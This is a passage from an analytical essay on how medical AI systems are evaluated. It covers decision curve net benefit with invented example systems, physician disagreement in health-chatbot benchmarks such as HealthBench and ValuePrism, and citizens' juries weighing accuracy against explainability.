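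The fraction t/(1 − t) works as an exchange rate between false positives and true positives. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. At exactly 20% he is undecided, so he must think that, among 100 men with that risk, the benefit to the 20 who have cancer just balances the harm to the 80 who would have an unnecessary biopsy. He therefore regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and each false positive counts for a quarter of a true positive. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5% means leaving a disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

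Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, and can choose between three systems. In the table, sensitivity is the share of ill people a system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. The numbers are invented.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill people found | False alarms | Net benefit at t = 5% | Net benefit at t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 80% | 90 | 180 | 0.081 | 0.045 |
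| System B | 75% | 92% | 75 | 72 | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| System C | 70% | 78% | 70 | 198 | 0.060 | 0.021 |

For system A at a threshold of 5%, the calculation is 90/1,000 − (180/1,000) × (0.05/0.95), or 0.090 − 0.009. The result, 0.081, means A is worth as much as a system that finds 81 of the ill people and raises no false alarms.

A is better at a threshold of 5% and B is better at 20%. A finds 15 more ill people than B but raises 108 more false alarms, or 7.2 for each extra case. Someone with a threshold of 5% accepts up to 19 false alarms per case, so she thinks the extra cases are worth the false alarms. Someone with a threshold of 20% accepts only four, so she does not. The two systems tie at a threshold of about 12%, where a person accepts up to 7.2 false alarms per case.

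System C finds fewer ill people and raises more false alarms than both other systems, so it is worse at every threshold, however one weighs missed cases against false alarms. But a hospital that compared C only with having no system might still buy it, because at thresholds between about 4% and 26%, C does better than following up either everyone or nobody. As in the dispute over placebo groups in the HIV trials, an option can be better than nothing and still worse than the available alternatives.

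The result is a partial ranking in which A and B are both above C but have no fixed order between them. Statement 4 is therefore only partly right. Pluralism may prevent a complete ranking that holds for everyone, but a hospital that bought C could not defend its choice by saying that values differ.

### Comparisons that survive disagreement

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues tested the method on 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. They compared biopsying every man, biopsying none, and using a statistical model to decide. Using the model was best at thresholds from about 10% to about 90%. The researchers estimated that men's thresholds might lie between 10% and 40%. At a threshold of 10%, a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and at 40% it is one and a half times as bad. Men who disagree that much about the harms should still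 agree to use the model.

We can run the same check on MASAI. Per 1,000 women, AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers than standard double reading and led to about 0.1 more false recalls. If we take those counts at face value, a false recall would have to be around 17 times as bad as a missed cancer for double reading to have the higher net benefit. Hardly anyone believes that, which is why people with different priorities could mostly agree about the trial. However, the calculation counts every cancer found as a gain, including any overdiagnosed ones.

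*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives advice on this basis. If one test has the highest net benefit across all reasonable thresholds, doctors should use it whatever the patient's preference. If the best option depends on the threshold, researchers should typically conclude that the benefit is unproven, or that the test is useful only where people hold a particular range of preferences. The advice suits a test being compared with existing practice, but "unproven" would be misleading for A and B. Both clearly help at the thresholds in the table, and people could know everything about how they perform and still have to choose between them.

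### The same values with fewer ill people

Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 people are ill. The systems' sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, and so are everyone's values. A finds 18 of the ill people and raises 196 false alarms, while B finds 15 and raises about 78.

| | Net benefit at t = 5% | Net benefit at t = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.008 | −0.031 |
| System B | 0.011 | −0.005 |
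| Follow up nobody | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, B is now better than A. There are fewer ill people to find and more healthy people to alarm, so each extra case that A finds comes with about 39 extra false alarms instead of 7.2. The systems now tie at a threshold of about 2.5%. For someone with a threshold of 20%, both systems are worse than following up nobody.

For these two systems, the threshold at which they tie comes from

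t/(1 − t) = 1.25 × (number ill ÷ number healthy)

where 1.25 is the 15-point difference in sensitivity divided by the 12-point difference in specificity. A group of hospitals that agreed on a threshold of 5% should therefore use A where more than about 4% of the people tested are ill, and B where fewer are. All of them would be following one universal standard, and it would lead them to buy different systems. A health ministry that instead ordered every hospital to use A would be giving some patients a worse system by their own values.

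Defenders of local criteria are therefore right that the setting matters, but they don't need pluralism to show it. The example assumes that each system's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every setting, but Epic's sepsis model shows why a hospital should check how a system performs on its own patients.

The threshold can also depend on facts. In an example from the guide by Vickers and colleagues, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of people who take it. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. Two clinics with the same values may therefore have different thresholds because they use different drugs. Before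 anyone treats a difference in thresholds as a difference in values, they should find out what treatment follows a positive result and how well it works.

### Patients who refuse to trade

Net benefit requires an exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms, and someone who thinks these harms are incommensurable may refuse to give one. Raz describes people who are indignant when offered money to leave their spouse for a month, though they have not calculated that companionship is worth more. He thinks that having that kind of relationship partly requires refusing to compare the two. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly argues that someone who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would think about what she owes her mother and her friend, without comparing their total value. A patient might likewise think that a hospital owes her a proper diagnosis, and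 that no number of scans avoided by other people could make up for missing her cancer.

The objection affects the choice between A and B, but not the verdict on system C, which loses without any need to trade one value against another. One reply is that a hospital that acts on some results and not on others has to set a threshold, and any threshold means accepting some number of false alarms for each case found. The committee in the earlier example that turned down 50 extra scans for each extra cancer was acting on a threshold above about 2%, whether or not its members thought of it that way.

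This reply proves less than it may seem to, because choosing between two goods doesn't show that they share a unit. Raz would say that a person can have good reasons for either choice. But net benefit doesn't need a unit that works everywhere. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry quotes the philosopher David Wiggins, who calls two values incommensurable if there is no general way in which they trade off across all situations. The philosopher Henry Richardson points out that this leaves open whether there is a true ranking in each particular conflict. A clinic can decide how many false alarms it will accept for one disease, one follow-up test and one group of patients without claiming anything about what health is worth in general. If it can't settle on one number, it can use a range.

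Someone might instead hold that finding an ill person always comes first, however many false alarms it takes, a view Chang calls trumping. In the original example, where 100 of the 1,000 people are ill, A misses ten of them, so a person who held this view should reject both A and B and have the hospital follow up everyone. Following up everyone has a higher net benefit than A only at thresholds below about 1.4%, where a person accepts more than 70 false alarms for each ill person found. Most people who feel that the two harms cannot be traded would probably accept far fewer false alarms than that, so there is some exchange rate they would refuse.

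A more serious difficulty is that the harms fall on different people. John Rawls objected to moral theories that let one person's gain compensate for another's hardship, and net benefit adds up gains and losses across everyone tested. The objection has a good answer when everyone tested faces similar risks. Nobody knows before the test whether she will be the missed case or the false alarm, so each person can weigh the two risks for herself. This answer fails if a system misses far more cases in one minority than in other groups, because members of that minority face worse risks than everyone else. Researchers can detect the problem by calculating net benefit separately for each group, but the formula does not determine how large a gap is unjust, so a minimum standard has to set that limit.

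Net benefit also leaves out anything that isn't a true or false positive, such as privacy, staff time or the burden of the test itself. To include the burden, Vickers and colleagues ask how many people it would be worth testing to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. Suppose A needs an unpleasant extra scan and B does not, and patients think the scan is worth doing on at most 80 people to find one case. A then loses 1/80, or 0.0125. At a threshold of 5% with 100 people ill, its score falls from 0.081 to 0.068, below B's 0.071. For less clear-cut results, Vickers and colleagues recommend a fuller decision analysis that includes more of the harms and costs. This can make the comparison more complete, but it also requires more exchange rates between values, which someone who thinks those values are incommensurable may refuse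 to give.

### Whose thresholds count

Researchers can report how a system performs without choosing a threshold for anyone. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* treats the exchange rate as subjective and recommends plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable rates in a graph called a decision curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and lists a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with decision curves, among the few that every study should report. If all developers published decision curves, a hospital could find its own threshold on the graph.

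The choice between A and B in a given setting depends on the range of thresholds that the people affected hold. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people are ill and everyone's threshold lies between 3% and 10%. People at 3% accept about 32 false alarms per case, while people at 10% accept only nine. They clearly disagree about values, but all of them should choose A. If only 20 people are ill, the same people should all choose B. But if 100 are ill and thresholds run from 5% to 20%, some patients should want A and others B, and further study of the systems' accuracy will not resolve their disagreement.

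Researchers have often estimated the range themselves. The 10% to 40% range for prostate biopsies was a judgement about what seemed likely, not a survey result. In their 2019 guide, which concerns only high-grade prostate cancer, Vickers and colleagues thought it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to require a risk above 20% before accepting a biopsy. Both ranges may be sensible, but in each case statisticians decided which preferences counted as reasonable, and a wider or narrower range can change which system ranks first.

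It also matters whom researchers ask. Vickers and Elkin's original paper refers to the threshold at which a patient would opt for treatment, while the later guide defines preference as how doctors value different outcomes for a patient, often after talking to her. A doctor who fears being blamed for a missed cancer may have a lower threshold than the patient who would undergo the biopsy. A useful survey would question the people who face both harms, after telling them what follow-up involves and how much treatment helps. Otherwise, some differences in their answers will reflect factual mistakes.

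If patients' thresholds fall on both sides of the tie, patients may not need to agree. When a system reports each patient's risk instead of a yes or no, the doctor can apply that patient's own threshold. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* mentions a proposal to design AI that can adapt to a patient's values, but considers it enough for doctors to understand what a system aims at and discuss this with the patient. Either approach works for a decision such as a biopsy, which each patient can accept or refuse. But a hospital that can afford only one system, with one setting for everyone, will have to give some patients a system they would not have chosen.

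## How far clinicians and countries disagree about a good answer

How many patients would have chosen a different system depends on how much people disagree about what makes a good answer. Health chatbots are a good case for measuring that disagreement because researchers have asked many physicians to judge the same answers. These physicians often disagree, and differing values are only one of several reasons.

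### How HealthBench defines a good answer

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a benchmark called HealthBench in 2025. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the next reply. To judge these replies, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, such as whether a reply tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

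Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a conversation about chest pain has three criteria: +9 for advising an ambulance, +6 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −8 for suggesting that the person drive to hospital. A reply that advises an ambulance but also suggests driving gets 9 − 8 = 1 point out of a possible 15, or 0.07. Whoever chose these numbers decided that the bad advice almost cancels out the good advice, but another physician might have taken off three points instead of eight.

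An automated grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. A grader can hardly do much better, because physicians often disagree about the same reply.

Physicians wrote all the criteria, and nobody wrote them as a patient, nurse, pharmacist or family caregiver. A physician can tell whether a reply is medically correct, but may not notice that a frightened parent would misunderstand it or that the patient couldn't afford the test it recommends.

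A second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as testing models on real chats from clinicians. Its questions should therefore be closer to those that arise in clinicians' work, but it doesn't add patients' views of what a good answer is.

### Physicians grading the same replies

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the data that OpenAI had published for checking its grader, in which 186 of the physicians judged replies against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Each of the 29,511 cases combined one conversation, one reply and one criterion, and exactly two physicians judged most of them. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

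The physicians marked replies as meeting the criterion 77% of the time. Two people marking replies at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but far from always. Doctors also disagree this much in other work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses were concordant 75% of the time overall but only 48% for borderline abnormalities.

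Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between the criteria accounted for 15.8%. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed a physician to be strict on one criterion and lenient on another, these differences accounted for about half of the variation previously attributed to the criteria. If physicians have stable but different priorities, such as caution or plain speaking, one would expect them to appear in this pattern.

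The remaining 81.8% of the variation depended on the case. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this as mostly disagreement, but it also includes differences in quality between replies, which physicians may agree about. They found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or clearly bad replies and split over those in between.

Some of the disagreement came from missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled many of the conversations by how much uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty is reducible if the user left out something relevant or phrased the question ambiguously, and irreducible if medicine has no clear answer.

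| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians (cases in which they disagreed divided by cases in which they agreed) by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (a factor of 1.01).

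Physicians with the same values can still disagree about a chatbot's answer because they imagine different patients. If someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen, without giving an age or mentioning any illness, one physician might imagine a healthy young adult and approve a reply that says yes, while another imagines an older patient with kidney disease and rejects it.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that these labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so they are poor predictors of which individual cases will divide physicians. Missing information could still account for many of the disagreements. If the conversations with missing information had divided physicians as rarely as those with no uncertainty, the table would show about 31% fewer disagreements. This calculation assumes that the missing information caused the difference, but vague conversations may also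 be harder to judge for other reasons.

The result for medical uncertainty doesn't show that values are unimportant. Not knowing which treatment works better is different from disagreeing about what treatment should achieve. Physicians who would choose different treatments can also agree on how to answer an unsettled question, for instance by explaining that the evidence is weak.

A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody asked the physicians whether a criterion belonged in the standard or how many points it deserved. Values would probably matter most in those decisions, but the physicians judged only whether replies met existing criteria.

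Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether evaluative wording in the criteria led to more disagreement and found a very small effect in that direction. They used three AI models to classify criteria as evaluative or not, and the share classified as evaluative varied widely by model, from 71% to 91%.

### Dilemmas chosen for their conflict

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built ValuePrism to look directly for disagreement about values. It is a set of 50 written dilemmas in which a physician must choose between two medically reasonable options. In one, a girl born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, but perhaps with severe disability, and nobody can yet predict the extent. Her parents want treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that the procedures are doing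 her more harm than they can justify. The physician can continue intensive care or take out the breathing tube and keep her comfortable.

Twenty-five American physicians each answered all 50 dilemmas. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.244, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two physicians picked at random would have chosen different options in a little over a third of the dilemmas. In 24 of the 50, neither option had more than 70% support.

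These numbers don't measure how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice, because Chandak and colleagues chose dilemmas that involved conflict. An AI model drafted the dilemmas, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed, often because the decision depended on clinical evidence or because it was clear who had the right to decide. Even after this selection, more than 70% of the physicians who answered chose the same option in the other 26 dilemmas. Most of these physicians probably came from academic medical centres, where the researchers did most of their recruiting, so the results may not hold for other American physicians, let alone those in other countries.

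Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each physician gave to Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. For each dilemma, they recorded whether each option promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0), then subtracted the second option's value from the first's to get a difference, Δ. If the first option promotes autonomy and the second violates it, Δ for autonomy is 2. They then looked for the weights w that best fit a person's choices in

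log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

where p is the probability of choosing the first option and the four terms stand for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Finally, they converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

As a group, the physicians gave autonomy 44% of the weight, but the estimates for individuals ranged from 17% to 81%. These individual estimates are imprecise because each person made only 50 choices, and for 14 of the 25 physicians the researchers could not rule out equal weights for all four principles. The estimates also depend on which principles each option is labelled as promoting or violating. When eight physicians independently relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether a principle was at stake at all.

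The researchers put each of the same dilemmas to 12 AI models ten times. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas. Models were almost as consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians most. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was this consistent on 46 of the 50 dilemmas when Chandak and colleagues tested it in July 2026.

Chandak and colleagues worry that a widely used chatbot would give every patient advice with the same leaning, while a patient who distrusts one doctor's priorities can ask another. GPT-5.2, for example, gave autonomy only 6% of the weight. But they compared ten answers from one model with single answers from 25 different people. One physician who answered the same dilemma ten times might be as consistent as a model. The priorities of eight of the 12 models also fell within the range they found among physicians. A chatbot's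 leaning is more worrying than a doctor's because of the number of patients it could affect.

### Adapting the criteria to Japan

Disagreement between countries has so far been easier to explain. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare. An AI model proposed changes, Japanese specialists accepted or rewrote them, and two other physicians reviewed each case. The resulting benchmark has 1,022 criteria. The researchers compared it with a plain machine translation of the originals, using replies from 18 AI models.

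The two versions ranked the models in much the same order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.817, which means that about 91% of model pairs were in the same order in both. A developer who only wanted to know which models were best could therefore have used the translation.

Verdicts on single criteria were much less stable. The researchers took the 44 conversations that needed no changes and graded the same replies under both sets of criteria. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, and on 25.5% of those the researchers classed as adapted to Japanese healthcare. Some of this was noise, because the automated grader also changed its verdict on 7.3% of the unchanged criteria.

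One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and the translated criterion required replies to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 replies met it, but 48 did after the researchers replaced the Brazilian numbers with Japan's, 119. Brazilian and Japanese physicians do not disagree here about what the patient should do. Many of the other changes were similar and concerned drugs sold in only one of the two countries, insurance rules, or the blood-pressure categories in national guidelines.

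A few changes may involve values. The translated version also took points off replies that did not suggest taking aspirin before the ambulance came, and the same reply scored much better under the Japanese version. Physicians who disagree about such advice may differ in how they weigh the benefit of early treatment against the risk of bleeding, or they may have different guidelines and medicines available.

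Points reveal differences in values better because they show how much each criterion matters. The Japanese specialists could change them, but the final version has new points for only 14 criteria. The specialists may have largely shared the original authors' priorities. But the AI model that drafted the changes had instructions to leave the points alone, and people who start from someone else's numbers tend to keep them, so physicians who set the points from scratch might have differed more.

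Hisada and colleagues also found that more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from HealthBench itself. In one case, a reply could earn 7 points and lose 10 for the same advice to stop taking a medicine. They blame this on several physicians writing criteria without reconciling them. If two of those physicians disagreed about the medicine, HealthBench's criteria combined their conflicting views into what looked like a single standard.

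Researchers can also write local criteria from the start. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians in China wrote 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. When other physicians answered 285 of the cases, their answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave AI models credit only for answers that met at least ten of the 30 criteria.

This is a large gap within one country between what physicians ask for and what physicians write. The physicians who answered may have rejected some of the criteria as unnecessary, or may have written short answers. As in the dispute over HIV trials, a standard can describe either what experts recommend or what people actually get. ClinConsensus bases its criteria on the first and its threshold on the second.

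### How much of the disagreement is about values

None of these studies gives the percentage of disagreement that comes from differences in values. In HealthBench, missing information may account for nearly a third of the disagreements in the conversations that physicians labelled. OpenAI's researchers attribute the disagreement in their data to vague criteria, ambiguous conversations, different specialties and different attitudes to risk. Only attitudes to risk are clearly about values, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the other causes.

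Most of the changes that Hisada and colleagues describe for Japan concern facts rather than values. ValuePrism is the best evidence of conflicting values, because everyone read the same information and reviewers removed dilemmas that depended on clinical evidence. Even in ValuePrism, two physicians may have disagreed about the newborn because one expected a much worse disability than the other.

Differing values can therefore divide physicians deeply when a case is a real dilemma, but nobody has counted how many of the questions people ask chatbots are such dilemmas. Standard-setters would do well to fill in missing details and correct local facts first, because this can remove disagreement without anyone giving up a value.

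### Recording disagreement in a benchmark

HealthBench gives each reply a single score, so its users can't see where physicians disagreed. Chandak and colleagues summarise a 2024 proposal by Sorensen and colleagues for AI that takes account of such differences. The proposal distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. The table applies each kind to the newborn on the ventilator and gives the matching test from *VITAL*, a health benchmark by Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025).

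| Kind of pluralism | What a chatbot would do for the parents | How VITAL tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explain the reasonable case for each option | Count how many of the relevant values a reply covers |
| Steerable | Give advice based on values the parents state, such as a religious duty to preserve life | Check whether the reply keeps to a requested value or point of view |
| Distributional | Recommend each option as often as a chosen group of people would | Compare the model's answers with those of people in surveys |

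Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. It suits parents who haven't made up their minds. In ValuePrism, the models did fairly well at it, mentioning on average 86% of the values on the two sides before recommending an option.

Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting what a population thinks, but it is a strange aim for medical advice. If physicians were split 55 to 45 over the newborn, a model that matched this split would give the parents advice that depended on chance, and they could get the opposite recommendation by asking again. Steerable pluralism would make the advice depend on the parents' values, which is a better reason for two families to get different advice.

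Sorensen and colleagues also describe three kinds of benchmark. A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each aim, such as safety and respect for the patient's wishes, for readers to weigh. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether users can make a system favour one aim over another, as a hospital does when it changes the decision threshold in a net benefit calculation. A jury-pluralistic benchmark records each judge's verdict and the rule for combining them, so someone who objects to a majority vote can apply another rule.

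HealthBench could move in the third direction fairly easily, because OpenAI has already published individual physicians' verdicts on the 34 general criteria. But two verdicts per case are too few to tell an even split among physicians from one physician's unusual opinion.

VITAL contains about 18,800 situations and questions, which Shetty and colleagues selected from existing surveys and collections of moral problems. They tested eight AI models. The simplest method, telling a model to include different perspectives, usually covered more of the relevant values than a more elaborate one in which the main model combined messages from smaller models representing different communities. But even the best result covered only 41% of those values. The elaborate method did relatively better at matching survey answers.

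The models included Llama 2 and an early version of ChatGPT, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. ValuePrism's 86% is for newer models, but it isn't comparable with the VITAL figure because it measures coverage of four broad principles, while VITAL lists values specific to each situation.

### Criteria taken from a guideline

Another response to disagreement is to take criteria from clinical guidelines instead of from individual physicians. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that criteria written by hand are subjective and hard to produce in large numbers. Its software starts from a lung cancer guideline, writes questions, searches the guideline and related evidence, and turns what it finds into criteria. The published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

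Chen and colleagues' criteria for a complete answer cover what it must contain, what it should contain, and what would be nice to have. Other criteria describe errors, from near misses to potentially catastrophic advice. A catastrophic error fails the whole answer, however good the rest is. In HealthBench, by contrast, points earned elsewhere can make up for a dangerous mistake. Chen and colleagues report 90% agreement with clinicians' judgements, compared with 55% to 75% among HealthBench's physicians, though the tasks were very different.

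Guidelines have clear advantages as the basis for a universal standard, because anyone can check a criterion against the published text, and when the guideline changes, the criteria can change for everyone at once. But the committee that writes a guideline also has to decide how much benefit justifies a treatment's side effects, so taking criteria from the guideline leaves that decision to the committee. National guidelines can differ, as Hisada and colleagues' blood-pressure example shows, and Chen and colleagues, most of whom work in China, used an American one.

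Guidelines also give physicians the least help where they need it most. Only seven of the 92 questions in GAPS concern cases that the guideline and related evidence cover only in part, and all five models tested did worst on these. GPT-5, the best of them, scored 0.45, compared with 0.72 on factual questions. When a guideline doesn't settle a case, the person or software writing the criteria still has to choose a good answer, and in GAPS that is largely software.

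### The values of the people who design the tests

A benchmark for pluralism can't avoid this problem, because its designers have to decide which views are reasonable and which values to count. Johnson (2026) argues in her thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, that benchmarks help shape what they are supposed only to measure, and that they can entrench one culture's assumptions. She recommends describing the range of values a model expresses instead of giving the model a single verdict.

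Such assumptions enter ValuePrism through its four principles, which come from an American textbook: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Someone who thinks that children have a duty to care for their parents, or that religious law settles a case, has to express this in terms of those principles. If none of them fits, the estimated weights will misrepresent what that person cares about.

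One situation in the VITAL benchmark is "donating a kidney when i have only one". VITAL counts how many values a reply covers, so a long discussion of culture, religion and generosity could score higher than a plain warning that the donor would have no working kidney left. By including this situation, VITAL treats it as a matter on which people can reasonably differ, whereas a doctor would put the medical fact first.

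Johnson's descriptive approach reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Her benchmark compares a model's answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Someone chose those questions and has to choose which country's answers to use. If a population is prejudiced against people with HIV, a model that closely matches its answers will reproduce that prejudice. Kazeev and Phan fear the same result from training on popular preferences.

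These objections apply at least as strongly to a benchmark with a single score, because its authors also choose what to count and then hide the disagreement in an average. If a benchmark publishes separate scores and individual verdicts, critics can change the weights and see whether the ranking changes. But they can't see the effect of values that the benchmark's authors never thought to include.

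### Separating values from missing information

Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement is about values by asking the same physicians about the same cases in several ways. They would need ordinary health questions as well as dilemmas, and many more than two physicians for each question. Physicians from several countries should take part, and patients could answer the same questions.

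Each participant would judge some cases as the user first wrote them and others with the missing details added. If physicians disagreed much less about the complete versions, missing information would be responsible for the difference. This would be a better test than the one in HealthBench, because researchers would assign the versions at random. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest a related step, in which physicians mark exactly what is missing for each combination of reply and criterion.

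They also want to show physicians the same case twice, some time apart. In a breast biopsy study they cite, pathologists who re-examined a borderline sample agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Without such a test, researchers could mistake a physician's inconsistency for a difference in values between two physicians.

Before making a recommendation, participants would also estimate the likely outcomes of each option, such as the newborn's chance of living with severe disability. If two physicians recommend different options because they expect different outcomes, they disagree about facts, and better evidence might settle it. If they have the same information and expect the same outcomes, but still recommend different options and each repeats that recommendation weeks later, they most likely disagree about values.

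## What changes when patients and the public help to set the criteria

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria and answered ValuePrism's dilemmas, and patients had no part in either. This is normal in medical AI research, although one striking figure on how often it happens should be read with some caution.

### How rarely patients take part

*Community-engaged artificial intelligence research* (Loftus, Balch and colleagues, 2024) searched three medical databases for articles published up to January 2023 and found community involvement in 21 of about 10,880 articles on healthcare AI, or 0.2%. Bielick and colleagues repeat the figure when they argue that communities should have authority over evaluation criteria.

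The figure measures something else, because Loftus and colleagues use "community" to mean any setting outside academic hospitals, and using data from such a setting was enough for a study to qualify. One of the 21 studies analysed 158,714 Twitter posts from American public health insurance bodies. Only one study involved community stakeholders in designing its system, which searches children's medical records for signs of abuse. Loftus and colleagues name community paediatricians and county child protection staff as the stakeholders, and mention no patients or parents.

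The total of 10,880 is an estimate. The researchers' broad search returned 20,791 records, and they assumed it had the same proportion of duplicates as their narrower search for community involvement, where removing duplicates reduced 86 records to 45. They read those 45 and rejected 24, but they did not screen the larger set in the same way. If they had counted all 45, the share would have been 0.4%. Their search also required the word "community" or "rural" in the title or abstract, so it would have missed an article that used only the term "patient involvement".

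Other counts are higher but still low. *Ensuring patient and public involvement in the transition to AI‐assisted mental health* (Zidaru, Morrow and Stockley, 2021) reviewed 144 articles and found patient involvement in five. The review included only articles that mentioned patients or the public in some role, so the share among all articles on AI in mental health is presumably smaller. Bielick and colleagues also cite a review in which 30% of studies of AI implementation meaningfully involved patients or community members in designing the evaluation. Those studies look at a later stage, when a hospital is already introducing a system whose main purpose is fixed.

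### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

A citizens' jury is a small, recruited group of lay people who hear evidence, deliberate and give a reasoned verdict. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of two juries held in Manchester and Coventry, England, in February 2019. The juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate.

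Each jury had 18 members and sat for five days. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants, matching them to the population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and as far as possible by their views on automation. They paid each juror £500. Both juries heard the same witnesses and considered the same four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and judging how likely an offender was to reoffend.

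For each use, jurors chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end. System B was as accurate as an expert, and people could learn which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than any expert and gave no explanation. The table shows the votes of all 36 jurors.

| | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
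|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A: least accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B: expert accuracy, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C: most accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons depended on what purpose an explanation would serve. Doctors don't usually explain to stroke patients how they reached the diagnosis, so the jurors saw little loss if an AI didn't either. On kidney transplants, one group said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted that there was one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they wanted people to be able to find bias in a decision and challenge it.

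van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should avoid a general right to an explanation and set different rules for different fields. This is a case for contextual criteria in the sense that Mussgnug gives the word "context", a kind of activity. The jurors gave no reason for hospitals in Manchester and Coventry to have different rules.

The choice of witnesses may partly explain the difference between health and other fields. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after a stroke. In the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from rejected applicants or offenders. A kidney patient's testimony makes the harm of a wrong match vivid, and a rejected applicant's might have done the same for the harm of an unfair shortlist.

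The organisers also set accuracy levels that would give jurors a clear choice between accuracy and explainability, whether or not real systems perform that way. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that for some medical problems, a simple model that people can follow is about as accurate as a complex one, so no trade-off is needed.

### Hospital patients in 43 countries

A much larger survey seems to contradict the juries. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in the COMFORT research network. The patients generally favoured AI in healthcare, but preferred explainable systems and wanted physicians to lead decisions.

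The way researchers ask the question could explain much of this. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues discuss, 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them to give up any accuracy for it. The size of the sacrifice matters too. The jurors had to choose between a system that was worse than an expert and one that was better, and a patient who would give up a little accuracy for an explanation might not give up that much.

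People seem to favour accuracy even without five days of deliberation. In one of the studies in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants read that more accurate AI is often less explainable, then used a slider to show how they would trade one for the other. They put accuracy first. This suggests that the juries' result came more from the forced choice than from the discussion.

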